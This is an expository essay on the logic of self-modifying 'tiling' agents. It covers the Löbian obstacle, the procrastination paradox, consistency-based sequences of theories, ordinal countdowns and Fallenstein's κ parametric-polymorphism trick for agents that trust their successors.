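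The commenter was not quite right to conclude that the step from "the next agent will press or have a proof" to "somebody will press" is invalid. $T_n$ has an axiom that lets it adopt the next theory's conclusions, and the step follows from that axiom. $T_n$ does not argue by induction, so it needs no base case. The sequence of theories does lack a base, because each theory depends on the next one being right. A countdown is still the remedy, since it would supply a base for both the sequence and an inductive argument.

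Another participant doubted that endless buck-passing could happen in real life, and asked whether the difficulty came only from the infinity. One reply was that even in the infinite case, a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. According to this reply, a formal model that doesn't capture this leaves out some part of how people reason, and researchers should be wary of relying on the model until they understand which part. The reply has some merit, because an onlooker can see from the agents' common rule that nobody will ever press the button, but $T_0$ proves the opposite. Adding the onlooker's conclusion to $T_0$ as an axiom would not fix this, because the resulting theory would be inconsistent.

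The person who had presented the paradox agreed that it depends on infinite buck-passing, but emphasized what it meant for the researchers' goal. They wanted agents that could build successors and trust them without limit, and an endless sequence of theories seemed to provide that. The button example shows that any such sequence proves something false. Agents that press the button are easy to design, but they lack the trust that the sequence was supposed to provide. The participant who had raised the doubt found this clarifying, but still found it hard to get worked up about one more failure when so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems.

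How much a finite world helps depends on what the agents know about it. If their axioms include that everything ends by step 100, a machine can check the claim "somebody presses", and a consistent theory does not prove such claims when they are false. The falsehoods in $T_0$ then cause no problem, and the last agent presses. If the agents know only that the line will end at some time, with no limit, they have another there-exists sentence instead of a number, and consistency alone does not guarantee that they will ever reach that time.

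## December 2013 and after: why prohibitions pass down the chain

The December 2013 workshop that produced the report on the button also produced an infinite sequence of theories, none of which proves anything false. Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein obtained it by weakening what each theory proves about the next. Each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, not that everything the next one proves is true. This is enough for a goal like keeping the valve shut.

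### What a parent can conclude from consistency

If a successor's theory $T'$ is consistent, every for-every sentence it proves is true, because otherwise $T'$ could also prove a counterexample, such as that the valve opens at step $m$.

To use this argument when choosing a successor, a parent has to carry it out in its own theory, before the child exists and without knowing what the child will prove. Peano Arithmetic is strong enough for that. It proves that whenever a machine's check of some number ends in "false", $T'$ can reproduce the check line by line. This one theorem covers every number and every checkable condition at once. A parent whose theory contains Peano Arithmetic and proves that $T'$ is consistent therefore also proves

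$$\mathrm{Pr}_{T'}(\varphi) \Rightarrow \varphi \quad \text{for every for-every sentence } \varphi.$$

This is the trust axiom limited to for-every sentences. It demands no more than the consistency of $T'$, since the two are equivalent even over elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than Peano Arithmetic (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018, *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*). The axiom implies consistency because "0 = 1" counts as a for-every sentence in which n plays no part, and trusting $T'$ about "0 = 1" means holding that $T'$ is consistent.

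A there-exists sentence such as "someone will press the button" gives no check to reproduce, because no finite computation can show that nobody will ever press it. Suppose a child reasons in Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent", and its parent reasons in Peano Arithmetic plus the true axiom "Peano Arithmetic is consistent". The parent can use the proof of Gödel's second theorem to conclude, correctly, that the child's theory is consistent. The child then builds a machine that presses the button when it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano Arithmetic. The child's theory proves that the machine will press the button, which is false, so the parent would be wrong to accept the proof on the grounds that the child's theory is consistent.

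The same child is completely reliable about the valve. Its false axiom adds no prohibitions to those that Peano Arithmetic already proves. Suppose the child's theory proves a for-every sentence G. Then Peano Arithmetic plus "G is false" proves that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. But "G is false" is a there-exists sentence, so if it is true, Peano Arithmetic already proves it, and adding it as an axiom changes nothing. This reasoning can be carried out in Peano Arithmetic plus "G is false", so that theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, which means that Peano Arithmetic proves G.

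### A sequence of sound theories

Fallenstein defines the sequence much as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff defined theirs. Let $\psi(n)$ again mean "the number $n$ does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC", and let Con(T) mean "T is consistent". Then

$$T_n \;=\; \text{Peano Arithmetic} \;+\; \big(\psi(n) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\big).$$

Only the end of the axiom is new. As before, Peano Arithmetic can prove $\psi(n)$ for any particular $n$, so $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent.

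If ZFC is consistent, so are all the theories, by the argument given earlier for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence. These theories are then also sound. The only axiom that $T_n$ adds to Peano Arithmetic states at most that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, which is true, so all the axioms and therefore all the theorems are true. This soundness argument does not work for the older sequence, because its axioms state that everything the next theory proves is true, including the false sentence that ZFC is inconsistent.

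The argument that can make an endless sequence collapse relied on each theory's trust in the next only to conclude that the next is consistent. Weakening the trust to consistency therefore gives no protection by itself. The danger lies in this general sentence:

*For every n, $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent.*

If Peano Arithmetic proved this sentence, Löb's theorem would again yield a proof that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. Fallenstein points out that Peano Arithmetic does not prove it, although the sentence is true and Peano Arithmetic proves each instance, for $n$ = 0, $n$ = 1 and so on. The condition about ZFC blocks the general proof here, as it did in the older sequence.

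No design could remove this gap. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had independently settled the matter decades earlier, in answer to a question of Gaifman's. As Łełyk and Walsh state the result, there is a computable sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent, but there is no such sequence for which Peano Arithmetic proves that every theory does this. Albert Visser had already published a sequence with the full trust axiom in 1988. His theories, like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, are consistent but not 1-consistent.

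Someone who doubts ZFC can manage with less. Fallenstein remarks that $\psi(n)$ may instead say that $n$ does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in $T_0$, the first theory of the very sequence under construction. If $T_0$ were inconsistent, the condition would fail at some $n$, and $T_0$ would be equivalent to one of the theories

$$P_0 = \text{Peano Arithmetic}, \qquad P_{k+1} = P_k + \mathrm{Con}(P_k).$$

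So the whole sequence is consistent as long as every $P_k$ is, which hardly anyone who uses Peano Arithmetic would deny.

As in the older sequence, the successors become weaker. Here $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is consistent, which $T_{n+1}$ cannot prove. Fallenstein estimates the loss with the proof-theoretic ordinal, a measure of a theory's strength. This ordinal never rises along the sequence, and a sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same one. An agent at that point can have endless successors that are as strong as itself by this measure. But the measure is coarse. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, notes that the most common version of it does not change when one adds true sentences of a class that includes every true sentence of arithmetic. The consistency statement that each successor loses is in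 this class.

### Endless rewrites

In the tiling model, a parent must rely on the child's proofs of sentences of the form "child does $b$ ⇒ G". If the goal G is a for-every sentence, and a machine can check whether the child does $b$, these are for-every sentences too, and the limited trust axiom covers them. The guarantee may keep its old form, "fallback or goal", if the fallback is also a for-every sentence. For example, "the valve never opens or the alarm never rings" fails only if there is a pair of steps, one at which the valve opens and one at which the alarm rings, and a machine can check any given pair.

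Fallenstein and Soares call this a more promising result than the descent from $W_7$ to $W_0$, which permits only seven rewrites. Each rewrite, even a trivial one, moves the agent up one theory, from $T_7$ to $T_8$ to $T_9$, and there is no last theory. Their example of a suitable property is "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world", which a machine can check for each ℓ if the environment is computable. The limited trust does not cover everything in their model. An agent in the model compares the expected value of an action with that of the fallback, and this comparison may depend on the entire future. They discount later rewards so that the limited trust covers the comparison.

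With these theories, the line of agents can pass the valve along forever by the same short proof as before. In that proof, the only claim an agent accepts from its successor is that the valve stays shut from some step on, which is a for-every sentence.

The short proof that led every agent to leave the button alone no longer works, because agent $n$ cannot adopt agent $n+1$'s proof that somebody will press later. An agent might find some other proof that a later agent will press, but $T_n$ is sound, so the conclusion would be true. The agents therefore cannot all defer, since each would then have proved something false. Some agent presses, though perhaps only because it found no reason to rely on later agents.

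### Asking for more than consistency

For goals beyond simple prohibitions, an agent would like its successor's theory to be more than consistent. Logicians classify sentences by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate at the front. A Π1 sentence starts with "for every" and a Σ1 sentence with "there is". A Π2 sentence has the form "for every m there is an n such that ...", and a Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an m such that for every n ...". In all of these, a machine can check the part that follows the opening phrases. Each further alternation raises the number by one.

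In Łełyk and Walsh's convention, a theory is *n*-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πn sentence. A 1-consistent theory is therefore consistent with every true for-every sentence. This matches the earlier description, that it proves no false there-exists sentence, because the negation of a false there-exists sentence is a true for-every sentence. In general, an *n*-consistent theory proves no false Σn or Π(n+1) sentence. So 1-consistency was enough for the lamp goal, which is Π2, but "from some time on, the valve stays shut" and "there is a limit that no wait exceeds" are Σ2 and require 2-consistency.

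For 2-consistency, an endless line is impossible. In December 2025, Łełyk and Walsh restated the theorem, which comes from Pakhomov and Walsh's paper: there is no recursively enumerable sequence of 2-consistent theories, each containing a modest amount of arithmetic, in which each proves the next 2-consistent. "Recursively enumerable" means that a program can list the sequence. The proof starts from the claim S that such a sequence does exist:

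1. Remove the first theory, $T_0$, from the list. It is still true of the rest that each theory proves the next 2-consistent. This truth is a Π2 sentence: for every theory in the list, there is a proof.
2. $T_0$ is 2-consistent, so it remains consistent when one adds this truth to it as an axiom.
3. $T_0$ also proves that $T_1$ is 2-consistent. With the added axiom, it therefore proves S, because the shortened list is an example of such a sequence.
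4. So S is consistent with elementary arithmetic.

Elementary arithmetic plus S can carry out these four steps, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the theory is inconsistent, and S is false.

For 1-consistency, the proof breaks down at the second step. A 1-consistent theory has to be compatible only with true for-every (Π1) sentences, whereas the truth in question is Π2. The failed proof does not by itself show that such a sequence exists, but Pakhomov and Walsh constructed a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each proves the next 1-consistent.

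Their construction uses IΣ2, which is Peano Arithmetic with induction limited to Σ2 properties. Theory $n$ is elementary arithmetic plus an axiom with two parts. The first part is that some number $p$ codes an IΣ2 proof of a false there-exists sentence. The second is that elementary arithmetic can be extended $p - n$ times in succession, each time by adding the statement that the theory so far is 1-consistent, and the result is still 1-consistent. Since IΣ2 is sound, no ordinary number can serve as $p$, so $p$ is nonstandard in every model of these theories. One can therefore subtract 1, 2, 3 and so on from $p$ without reaching 0, and each theory has one more layer than the next.

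The axiom is false, but adding it does not lead to proofs of false there-exists sentences. A 1-consistent theory remains 1-consistent when one adds the claim that it is not, just as Peano Arithmetic remains consistent when one adds the claim that it is inconsistent. However, the claim that IΣ2 proves a false there-exists sentence is itself a false Σ2 sentence. Peano Arithmetic refutes it, so no agent could consistently use these theories together with Peano Arithmetic.

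A later construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids this defect. It can start from Peano Arithmetic, and it adds to each theory the axiom that the next one is 1-consistent, provided that certain there-exists sentences are true. Those sentences are all true, and every axiom is then true, so the theories are sound.

### Why the button argument does not rule this out

These results seem to conflict with the argument about the button, which used trust only in sentences of the form "some later agent presses". If each theory proves the next 1-consistent, agent $n$ can accept such sentences from agent $n+1$. Every agent should then find the short proof and defer. But their theories are 1-consistent, so what they prove about the button is true, and some agent does press.

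The conflict disappears once one accounts for the agents' search limits. An agent defers only if it finds its proof within its limit, and that proof has to include a proof that the next theory is 1-consistent. With the ZFC condition, this part is easy, since the proof in $T_n$ only requires checking the number $n$. It is much harder in Pakhomov and Walsh's sequence, where the proof in theory $n$ requires verifying every there-exists sentence that IΣ2 proves by a proof numbered up to $n$. This means finding an example for each sentence, and the examples can be extraordinarily large.

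Some such growth is unavoidable in any computable sequence of this kind. Suppose agent $n$ has a limit of $10^n$ symbols, or any other limit that the theories can prove to be finite. If every agent from some step on found the short proof, nobody would press the button after that step, and their theories would have proved a false there-exists sentence, which 1-consistent theories cannot do. So infinitely many agents fail to find the proof in time and press the button.

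Trust limited to there-exists sentences ruins a line of agents only if every agent can establish that trust within its resource limits. Agents in an endless line can correctly trust their successors about goals to be reached eventually, but the resources needed to confirm that trust outgrow any limit that the agents' theories can prove to be finite.

### Sequences that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked whether 2-consistency might allow an endless sequence that is harder to describe, such as one that a computer could work out only if it could look up whether any given program halts. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula presents the sequence. The formula can be true of $n$ and $k$ when $k$ is an axiom of $T_n$, or it can pick out, for each $n$, a program that lists the axioms of $T_n$.

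In the second case there is a further choice. $T_n$ may prove that *whatever program the formula picks out next* lists a 2-consistent theory, or it may prove this directly about the particular program. For 2-consistency, their results are these:

| How the sequence is given | A sequence exists with a formula that is | No sequence exists with a formula that is |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom by axiom | Σ2; also Π1, over a stronger base theory | Σ1 |
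| By programs, with each theory referring to the next through the formula | Π2, over a stronger base theory | Σ2 |
| By programs, with each theory referring to the next program directly | (no positive result) | Σ2, if each theory proves that the formula picks out some next program |

With the halting device, the answer is yes for a sequence given axiom by axiom and no for one given by programs (subject, in the last row, to the extra condition). This doesn't help a line of agents in a computable world, because a simulation of agent 0 and its surroundings would produce each successor's program in turn. A program could therefore list the whole sequence, which the theorem rules out.

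Pakhomov and Walsh also examined a much stronger kind of trust, for sentences that begin "for every set of numbers", which logicians call Π¹₁ sentences. "This countdown always stops" is an example, since it means that no set of numbers encodes an endless descent. There is no endless sequence of theories in which each one extends ACA₀, a standard theory of numbers and sets, proves no false Π¹₁ sentence, and proves that the next theory proves no false Π¹₁ sentence. This holds for sequences of any complexity, because a set can encode an entire sequence, so the argument by removing the first theory does not need to mention programs.

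Each such theory therefore has an ordinal rank, which falls at every hand-off. For theories above a certain strength, this rank equals the theory's proof-theoretic ordinal. An agent that wants to accept its successors' proofs that newly invented countdowns stop will thus belong to a line of agents that eventually ends.

Even plain consistency may not allow an endless descent if agents use only theories that mathematicians would recognise. Walsh observes that every known endless descent relies on self-reference or some other trick, as the condition about ZFC illustrates. The theories that arise in practice, from weak arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, appear to be well-ordered by consistency strength, which would make every descent through them finite. Nobody has proved this, because nobody has defined what makes a theory "natural".

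### Prohibitions that hide a "there exists"

The argument from consistency to truth needs a computable world, so that a machine can check whether the valve was open at step $m$. It also needs the successor's theory to describe the valve correctly. If the theory's axioms are wrong about the wiring, it can be consistent and still prove that the valve will stay shut when it is about to open. Restricted trust protects an agent against its successor's errors of logic, but not against errors about the world that both share.

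A safety goal can still be a for-every sentence when chance is involved, provided a machine can calculate the probabilities exactly. An example is "for every t, the probability that the valve opens by step t is at most one in a thousand." The corresponding claim about the button is that the probability of somebody eventually pressing it is at least 999 in a thousand. This means that for every margin, there is a step by which the probability of a press is no more than that margin below 999 in a thousand. That is a Π2 sentence, so it needs 1-consistency.

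Some safety properties are not for-every sentences. One example is the rule that no agent may start a program that runs forever. It is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition because a violation becomes final when an agent starts such a program. But no machine can in general recognise the violation, because the rule has the form "for every program an agent starts, there is a step at which it halts."

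Rules that require agents to keep their options open often put a "there is" inside a "for every". For example, a rule for the line might require that after every step, some sequence of actions would return the valve to working order. Suppose a successor reasons in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, and locks the reset switch behind a device that opens when it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano Arithmetic. The successor's theory proves that waiting long enough will always free the switch. A parent that believes only that this theory is consistent has no justification for accepting the proof, and the switch will in fact never be free.

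Limiting the length of the recovery turns the rule back into a prohibition. If there are finitely many possible actions, a machine can try every sequence of up to 100 of them after each step, so "recovery within 100 steps is always possible" is a for-every sentence. But somebody has to choose the limit, with the same risks as for any deadline. A more demanding version requires that the agents can always return the valve to a condition in which it will never open again. This adds another "for every" at the end and makes the sentence Π3. To trust a successor about all sentences of that form, an agent has to believe that the successor's theory is 2-consistent, and no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent.

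## 2013 to 2015: deadlines, countdowns and unknown horizons in a chain of agents

A step limit turns the goal of pressing the button into a prohibition, just as the limit of 100 steps did for the rule about recovery. If the goal is "some agent presses the button by step 7", the agents need no more trust in one another than they do for the valve.

### Pressed by step 7

Let $d_n$ stand for "some agent from $n$ to 7 presses the button". A machine can check whether $d_n$ is true by simulating the line through step 7, so a consistent theory that contains Peano Arithmetic never proves a false $d_n$.

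The agents follow the same button rule as before, except that agent $n$ now needs a proof of $d_{n+1}$ to defer. Suppose that each agent's theory proves only that the next agent's theory is consistent. It is easiest to start at the end of the line:

1. $d_8$ is false, because no agent's number is both at least 8 and at most 7. Agent 7 finds no proof of it, so agent 7 presses.
2. Agent 6 knows from agent 7's code that agent 7 either presses or has a proof of $d_8$. A consistent theory does not prove $d_8$, so agent 7 will press. Agent 6 leaves the button alone.
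3. Agent 5 knows that agent 6 either presses or has a proof of $d_7$. A consistent theory proves $d_7$ only if it is true. Somebody therefore presses by step 7 in either case, and agent 5 defers too.

Agents 4 to 0 reason as agent 5 does. The first seven agents wait, agent 7 presses, and everyone's expectation is correct. Almost the same argument left the button unpressed in the endless line, but here agent 7's press does not depend on a successor.

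Even with a deadline, the agents cannot all use the same theory. Suppose they all reason in Peano Arithmetic. Before agent 6 can defer, it has to rule out that agent 7 will find a proof of $d_8$. Since $d_8$ is as plainly false as 0 = 1, this amounts to proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If agent 7 searches only for proofs up to some maximum length, the claim is finite and agent 6 could prove it in principle. But the direct way is to check every possible proof up to that length, which is the work agent 6 wanted to leave to its successor. So agent 6 would press, agent 5 would face the same problem with agent 6, and so on back to agent 0, which would press at once. The deadline removes the need to trust a successor about there-exists sentences, but the Löbian obstacle remains because it already arises for 0 = 1.

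A short list of theories is enough for a line of agents with a deadline at step 7. Agent 7 can reason in Peano Arithmetic, agent 6 in Peano Arithmetic plus "Peano Arithmetic is consistent", and so on up to agent 0, with each theory adding the statement that the one below it is consistent. The seven added statements cover the seven hand-offs between the eight agents. Fallenstein and Soares found a similar descent unsatisfactory because the agent could rewrite itself only seven times, but this line needs no more than that. If the line also has to guard the valve forever, the agents can use Fallenstein's endless sequence of sound theories for both jobs.

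### What the date costs

Under this goal, a press at step 2 is no better than a press at step 7, so every agent except the last may wait. If they all wait and the button sticks at step 7, there is no second attempt, whereas the original goal would have allowed one at step 8.

The date can also be wrong. Suppose the button is under a cover, and one agent has to walk to it, the next has to lift the cover and a third has to press. Agent 5 is the last that can start. If the line begins at step 6, or nobody knew about the cover, no action leads to a press in time, so an agent that acts only with a proof of success will do nothing. A press at step 8 counts as a failure, even though whoever chose the date might have been nearly as happy with it.

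After the deadline at step 7, the goal has been either achieved or lost for good, so nothing the agents do can affect it. Fallenstein and Soares's agent may take any action that it can prove is at least as good as the fallback. Every action now trivially meets that standard, so the check no longer stops a bad suggester. Unless the agents have another goal that does not expire, such as the one about the valve, the check would let them take the machinery apart.

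If agent 7 can replace "by step 7" with "by step 14", agent 14 can extend the deadline again, and the chain can defer the goal forever even though every agent has a deadline. To prevent this, a limit that agents can renew has to shrink with each renewal.

### A number that falls at each hand-off

Instead of a date, the agents can pass on a number along with the goal, under this rule:

*An agent that holds a number either presses the button or hands the goal on with a smaller number.*

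No whole number is smaller than 0, so an agent that holds 0 has to press. The number an agent holds is the decreasing quantity from the proof about the waiting program, but here it is part of the agents' instructions.

The rule is a prohibition. Each agent has its own share of it, any violation happens at a particular hand-off, and a machine can check every hand-off. "All agents from $n$ on obey the rule" is therefore a for-every sentence, and a line of agents can pass it along with the same short proof used for the valve, trusting only in consistency. To prove from the rule that the press eventually happens, an agent needs only the theorem that a whole number cannot fall for ever, which Peano Arithmetic proves. This step requires no trust in other agents. The agents have thus split an eventual goal into a prohibition that every successor must respect and a fact about numbers that the first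 agent can prove by itself.

A countdown also works better after a late start, because the first agent sets the number when it begins. But that agent still commits to a press within a fixed number of hand-offs, such as seven, and it may not know enough to choose the number well.

Starting the countdown at an infinite ordinal lets the agents choose its length later. An agent that starts with ω must name a whole number at the first hand-off, but it can observe its environment before choosing.

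Larger ordinals allow for several such choices. Suppose the button lies behind three locked doors. Behind each door is a corridor whose length is unknown until someone opens the door, and each hand-off moves the job forward by one pace. The first agent holds ω·3, which is three copies of ω in a row. It opens the first door, sees a corridor of 40 paces, and hands over ω·2 + 40. Forty hand-offs later, an agent holds ω·2 at the second door. It sees 12 paces and hands over ω + 12. The agent at the third door holds ω, sees 100 paces and hands over 100. The agent that receives 0 presses the button. The job took 155 hand-offs, a number nobody could have given at the start. If the number of doors were also unknown but written on a sign at the entrance, the first agent could start from ω² and replace it with ω·5 after reading "five".

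This flexibility means the rule doesn't force the agent at the second door to open it. The agent could hand over ω + 1,000,000 and leave a million successors standing in front of the door. The button still gets pressed eventually, but once ω is involved, the rule sets no limit on the delay that can be stated in advance.

The countdown also cannot increase. Suppose an agent holds 5 and finds that a wall has collapsed, so the way round takes 8 hand-offs. The agent cannot hand over 8 under the rule, and it cannot press from where it stands. If the line had begun with ω·4, the agent would have had one spare ω for the detour.

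The first agent cannot simply start from an enormous ordinal, because it has to recognise that countdowns from its starting point always stop, and every theory can prove this only up to some limit. Peano Arithmetic can prove it for each ordinal built from ω by adding, multiplying and raising to powers, such as $\omega^{\omega^{\omega}}$. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1943 that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove it for ε₀, the first ordinal beyond all of these. An agent that reasons in Peano Arithmetic will therefore reject a countdown from ε₀, although such countdowns also always stop.

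This matters most when successors are cleverer than their predecessors. A successor may discover a longer ordering and prove that every countdown in it ends, but accepting such proofs requires trust in Π¹₁ sentences, and that trust cannot be maintained through an infinite sequence of theories. In practice, the first agent has to choose an ordering, and all its successors have to keep their countdowns within it.

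### An unnamed number

A third approach refers to a finite number without choosing one. Benja Fallenstein introduced it in *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* (2012), using a game against an opponent who sets traps. The player starts with a score of 1. In each round the opponent shows the player a program, and the player can take the winnings and leave, double the score, or self-destruct and lose everything. After each doubling, the program just shown makes the next move, in response to a new program from the opponent. So the player should double only on a program that never self-destructs, and that doubles only on programs that never self-destruct, and so on.

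A sequence of successively weaker theories, such as $W_7$ to $W_0$, helps the player only for a fixed number of rounds. PA(0) is Peano Arithmetic, and PA($n+1$) is PA($n$) plus the trust axiom for PA($n$).

Fallenstein's way out was to let the theory speak about an unspecified rung of the ladder. Add a new symbol κ to the language of arithmetic, to stand for some number. The theory $T_\kappa$ is Peano Arithmetic together with, for each φ,

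$$\kappa > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \forall x\,\big(\mathrm{Pr}_{T_\kappa}(\varphi(x)) \Rightarrow \varphi(x)[\kappa-1]\big),$$

where $\varphi(x)[\kappa-1]$ is $\varphi(x)$ with κ−1 written in place of κ. If $T_\kappa$ proves "the valve stays shut for κ steps" and κ is above 0, then the valve stays shut for κ−1 steps. The theory trusts its own proofs, at the price of one step each time.

Fallenstein called this the parametric polymorphism trick, after the programming-language feature that lets one piece of code work on any type of data. Here, one theory works whatever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms are trivially true. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is $n$. Then everything that $T_\kappa$ proves is also true when κ is $n$. Next, let κ be $n+1$, and take any φ that $T_\kappa$ proves. The sentence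 φ[κ−1] now means what φ means when κ is $n$, so it is true. The axioms are therefore true when κ is $n+1$, and by induction for every ordinary number.

The condition κ > 0 protects the argument from Löb's theorem. When φ is "0 = 1", which does not mention κ, the axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, then $T_\kappa$ is consistent". If $T_\kappa$ proved κ > 0, it would therefore prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. But it cannot prove κ > 0, because its axioms are also true when κ is 0.

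The player can now use $T_\kappa$. Call a program safe for $n$ steps if no chain of at most $n$ moves that starts with it ends in self-destruction. Let the agent A double on a program $p$ only if it finds a proof in $T_\kappa$ that $p$ is safe for κ steps, and otherwise take the winnings. A can prove that A itself is safe for κ steps:

1. If A doubles on $p$, then by A's code, $T_\kappa$ proves that $p$ is safe for κ steps.
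2. If κ > 0, the trust axiom gives that $p$ is safe for κ−1 steps.
3. A never self-destructs on its own move, and whatever it hands the game to is safe for κ−1 further steps. So A is safe for κ steps.
4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove, since every program is safe for 0 steps.

A will therefore double on an exact copy of itself, with the same theory. None of the endless sequences allows that, because each successor in them has to use the next theory. Fallenstein reached this version on the third attempt. The first attempt used a different theory, whose trust axiom referred to the ladder PA(κ), and its proof had a mistake. The second used an axiom like the one above but without the variable $x$, so it covered only sentences about one program at a time. Step 2 makes a claim about all programs $p$ at once, which the variable makes possible.

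An outside observer can draw a stronger conclusion than A can. The axioms are true for every value of κ, so anything A accepts is safe for any number of steps, and therefore forever. A cannot make this inference in $T_\kappa$. If a proof in $T_\kappa$ ends in a sentence that does not mention κ, replacing κ with 0 throughout the proof turns the trust axioms into sentences that begin "if 0 > 0", which Peano Arithmetic proves. So every sentence without κ that $T_\kappa$ proves is also provable in Peano Arithmetic, and the most A can establish about itself by this route is that it is safe for κ steps.

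The trust axiom is enough for guarding the valve. Suppose the agent at step $t$ has the goal "the valve stays shut through step $t+\kappa$". Its successor, one step later, acts only on proofs of "the valve stays shut through step $(t+1)+\kappa$". The trust axiom lets the first agent conclude from such a proof that the valve stays shut through step $(t+1)+(\kappa-1)$, which is step $t+\kappa$. The axiom shortens the guarantee by one step, but the successor also starts one step later, so the same goal passes down the line without weakening.

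### The button by step t + κ

The eventual goal can take the same form: "some agent presses the button by step $t+\kappa$". A theorem of $T_\kappa$ has to be true for every value of κ, including 0, so this goal can be a theorem only if some agent presses the button by step $t$, even though κ could be a billion.

In the old argument for deferral, the agent at step $t$ reasons that its successor will either press at step $t+1$ or have a proof that somebody presses by step $(t+1)+\kappa$. If κ > 0, a press at step $t+1$ is early enough, and in the second case the trust axiom gives a press by step $t+\kappa$. If κ = 0, the argument fails because the deadline is step $t$, and a press at step $t+1$ is too late. No other argument can work either. Replacing κ with 0 in any proof in $T_\kappa$ of "if agent $t$ defers, somebody presses by step $t+\kappa$" gives a proof in Peano Arithmetic of "if agent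 $t$ defers, somebody presses by step $t$". If nobody has pressed before step $t$, this implies that agent $t$ doesn't defer.

So the agent never defers, and the procrastination paradox cannot arise, because the goal has changed from pressing the button "some day" to pressing it "now". Finitary fairness also involved an unspecified number, but it only required that *some* value work, whereas this goal must hold for *every* value of κ. A valve that is shut through step $t+\kappa$ for every κ stays shut for ever, as intended, but a button that somebody presses by step $t+\kappa$ for every κ gets pressed at step $t$.

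That answer is acceptable when the button is in reach. When the button is under a cover two steps away, the agent needs a proof that walking over to it leads to a press by step $t+\kappa$. The earliest possible press is at step $t+2$, and $T_\kappa$ does not prove that κ is at least 2. An agent that needs a proof before it acts will therefore never start walking, so the line does not procrastinate but still never presses the button. The same problem affects every plan that takes more than one step.

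### Telling the agent that κ is at least 2

One could add an axiom that κ is large enough. Suppose a theory has the axiom κ ≥ $m$, for some $m \geq 1$, and a trust axiom that applies to the whole theory, including κ ≥ $m$.

1. The theory proves κ ≥ $m$, because that is an axiom.
2. It also proves that it proves κ ≥ $m$, since a machine can check the one-line proof.
3. κ is above 0, so the trust axiom applies. With κ−1 in place of κ, it gives κ−1 ≥ $m$, which is κ ≥ $m+1$.

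The same three steps then give κ ≥ $m+2$, κ ≥ $m+3$ and so on, and no ordinary number is that large. The theory is in fact inconsistent because it proves its own consistency. It proves κ > 0, so it unconditionally trusts its own proofs of sentences that do not mention κ, including "0 = 1".

One can avoid the collapse by leaving the trust axiom unchanged, so that it still refers only to $T_\kappa$, and adding κ ≥ $m$ only to the agent's theory. This enlarged theory is true for every κ ≥ $m$. But an agent that assumes κ ≥ 2 can no longer approve a successor that also assumes κ ≥ 2. If such a successor proves φ, then $T_\kappa$ proves "if κ ≥ 2, then φ". The trust axiom turns this into "if κ−1 ≥ 2, then φ[κ−1]", and to use it the parent would need to know that κ ≥ 3. The parent can approve a successor that assumes κ ≥ 1, because the condition is then κ−1 ≥ 1, which follows from κ ≥ 2.

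So the agent with κ ≥ 2 can walk to the button, its successor with κ ≥ 1 can lift the cover, and the next agent, with no added axiom, has to press. Adding the axiom κ ≥ $m$ allows $m$ hand-offs before the press. This is again a countdown, and someone has to choose its starting value.

*How to cheat Löb's Theorem* considers adding the axioms κ > 1, κ > 2, κ > 3 and so on, all at once, to the first version of the method, whose trust axiom refers to the ladder PA(κ). The enlarged theory is consistent by the compactness theorem, and it proves whatever any PA($n$) proves. But κ is now larger than every standard natural number, so "by step $t+\kappa$" allows a press at a nonstandard step.

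In a later variant, the agent can ask a device whether κ is greater than a number of its choice, and the device always answers yes. These agents can approve endless successors without losing strength, and their plans can be any length. They are again vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, as the variant's inventor conceded, and they reliably achieve only safety goals.

### What κ would mean to an agent

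Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took up the method in their 2013 paper on tiling agents, but doubted whether they understood what it would mean for an agent to believe in κ. Their doubt seems right. Perhaps the best reading is that the world, or at least the agent's responsibility, ends at step $t+\kappa$. A person who does not know when the world will end still learns something by waking up every morning, but an agent that reasons in $T_\kappa$ must still allow, after a thousand steps, that κ is 0 and the present step is the last. If it had good evidence that at least three more steps were coming, it could use that evidence only by going back to a countdown.

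By the summer of 2015, researchers at a MIRI workshop had begun calling the method model polymorphism. Demski summarized its status in *Vingean Reflection*, crediting the ideas to the workshop's discussions. According to Demski, both the method and the sequence of theories that trust one another only to be consistent solve the two standard test problems, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Demski still considered the existing solutions far from satisfactory, and thought the difficulty was saying clearly what was wrong with them. The claim about the paradox is correct, but it covers only whether an agent puts off the goal and doesn't address a button that takes three steps to press.

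The workshop looked for harder tests, including one for agents with strict safety requirements. Most such agents would prefer to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe later. The agents with endless sequences of theories avoid this by rewriting themselves into the next theory whenever they examine their own code. An agent with κ can keep its code unchanged, and so passes. Yudkowsky argued that it failed in spirit, since it trusts its later self only because that self is later. It still wants its successors to be different, and the passage of time happens to provide the difference it wants.

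In another test, an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook, and needs it again a week later. The entry shows that the agent once had a proof, but inferring the theorem from that requires the trust axiom for the agent's own theory. With κ, the agent can infer only "if κ > 0, then the theorem holds". Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should act on "this is provable", or "it is provable that this is provable", as if it had the theorem itself. This solves the notebook problem but does not remove the Löbian obstacle.

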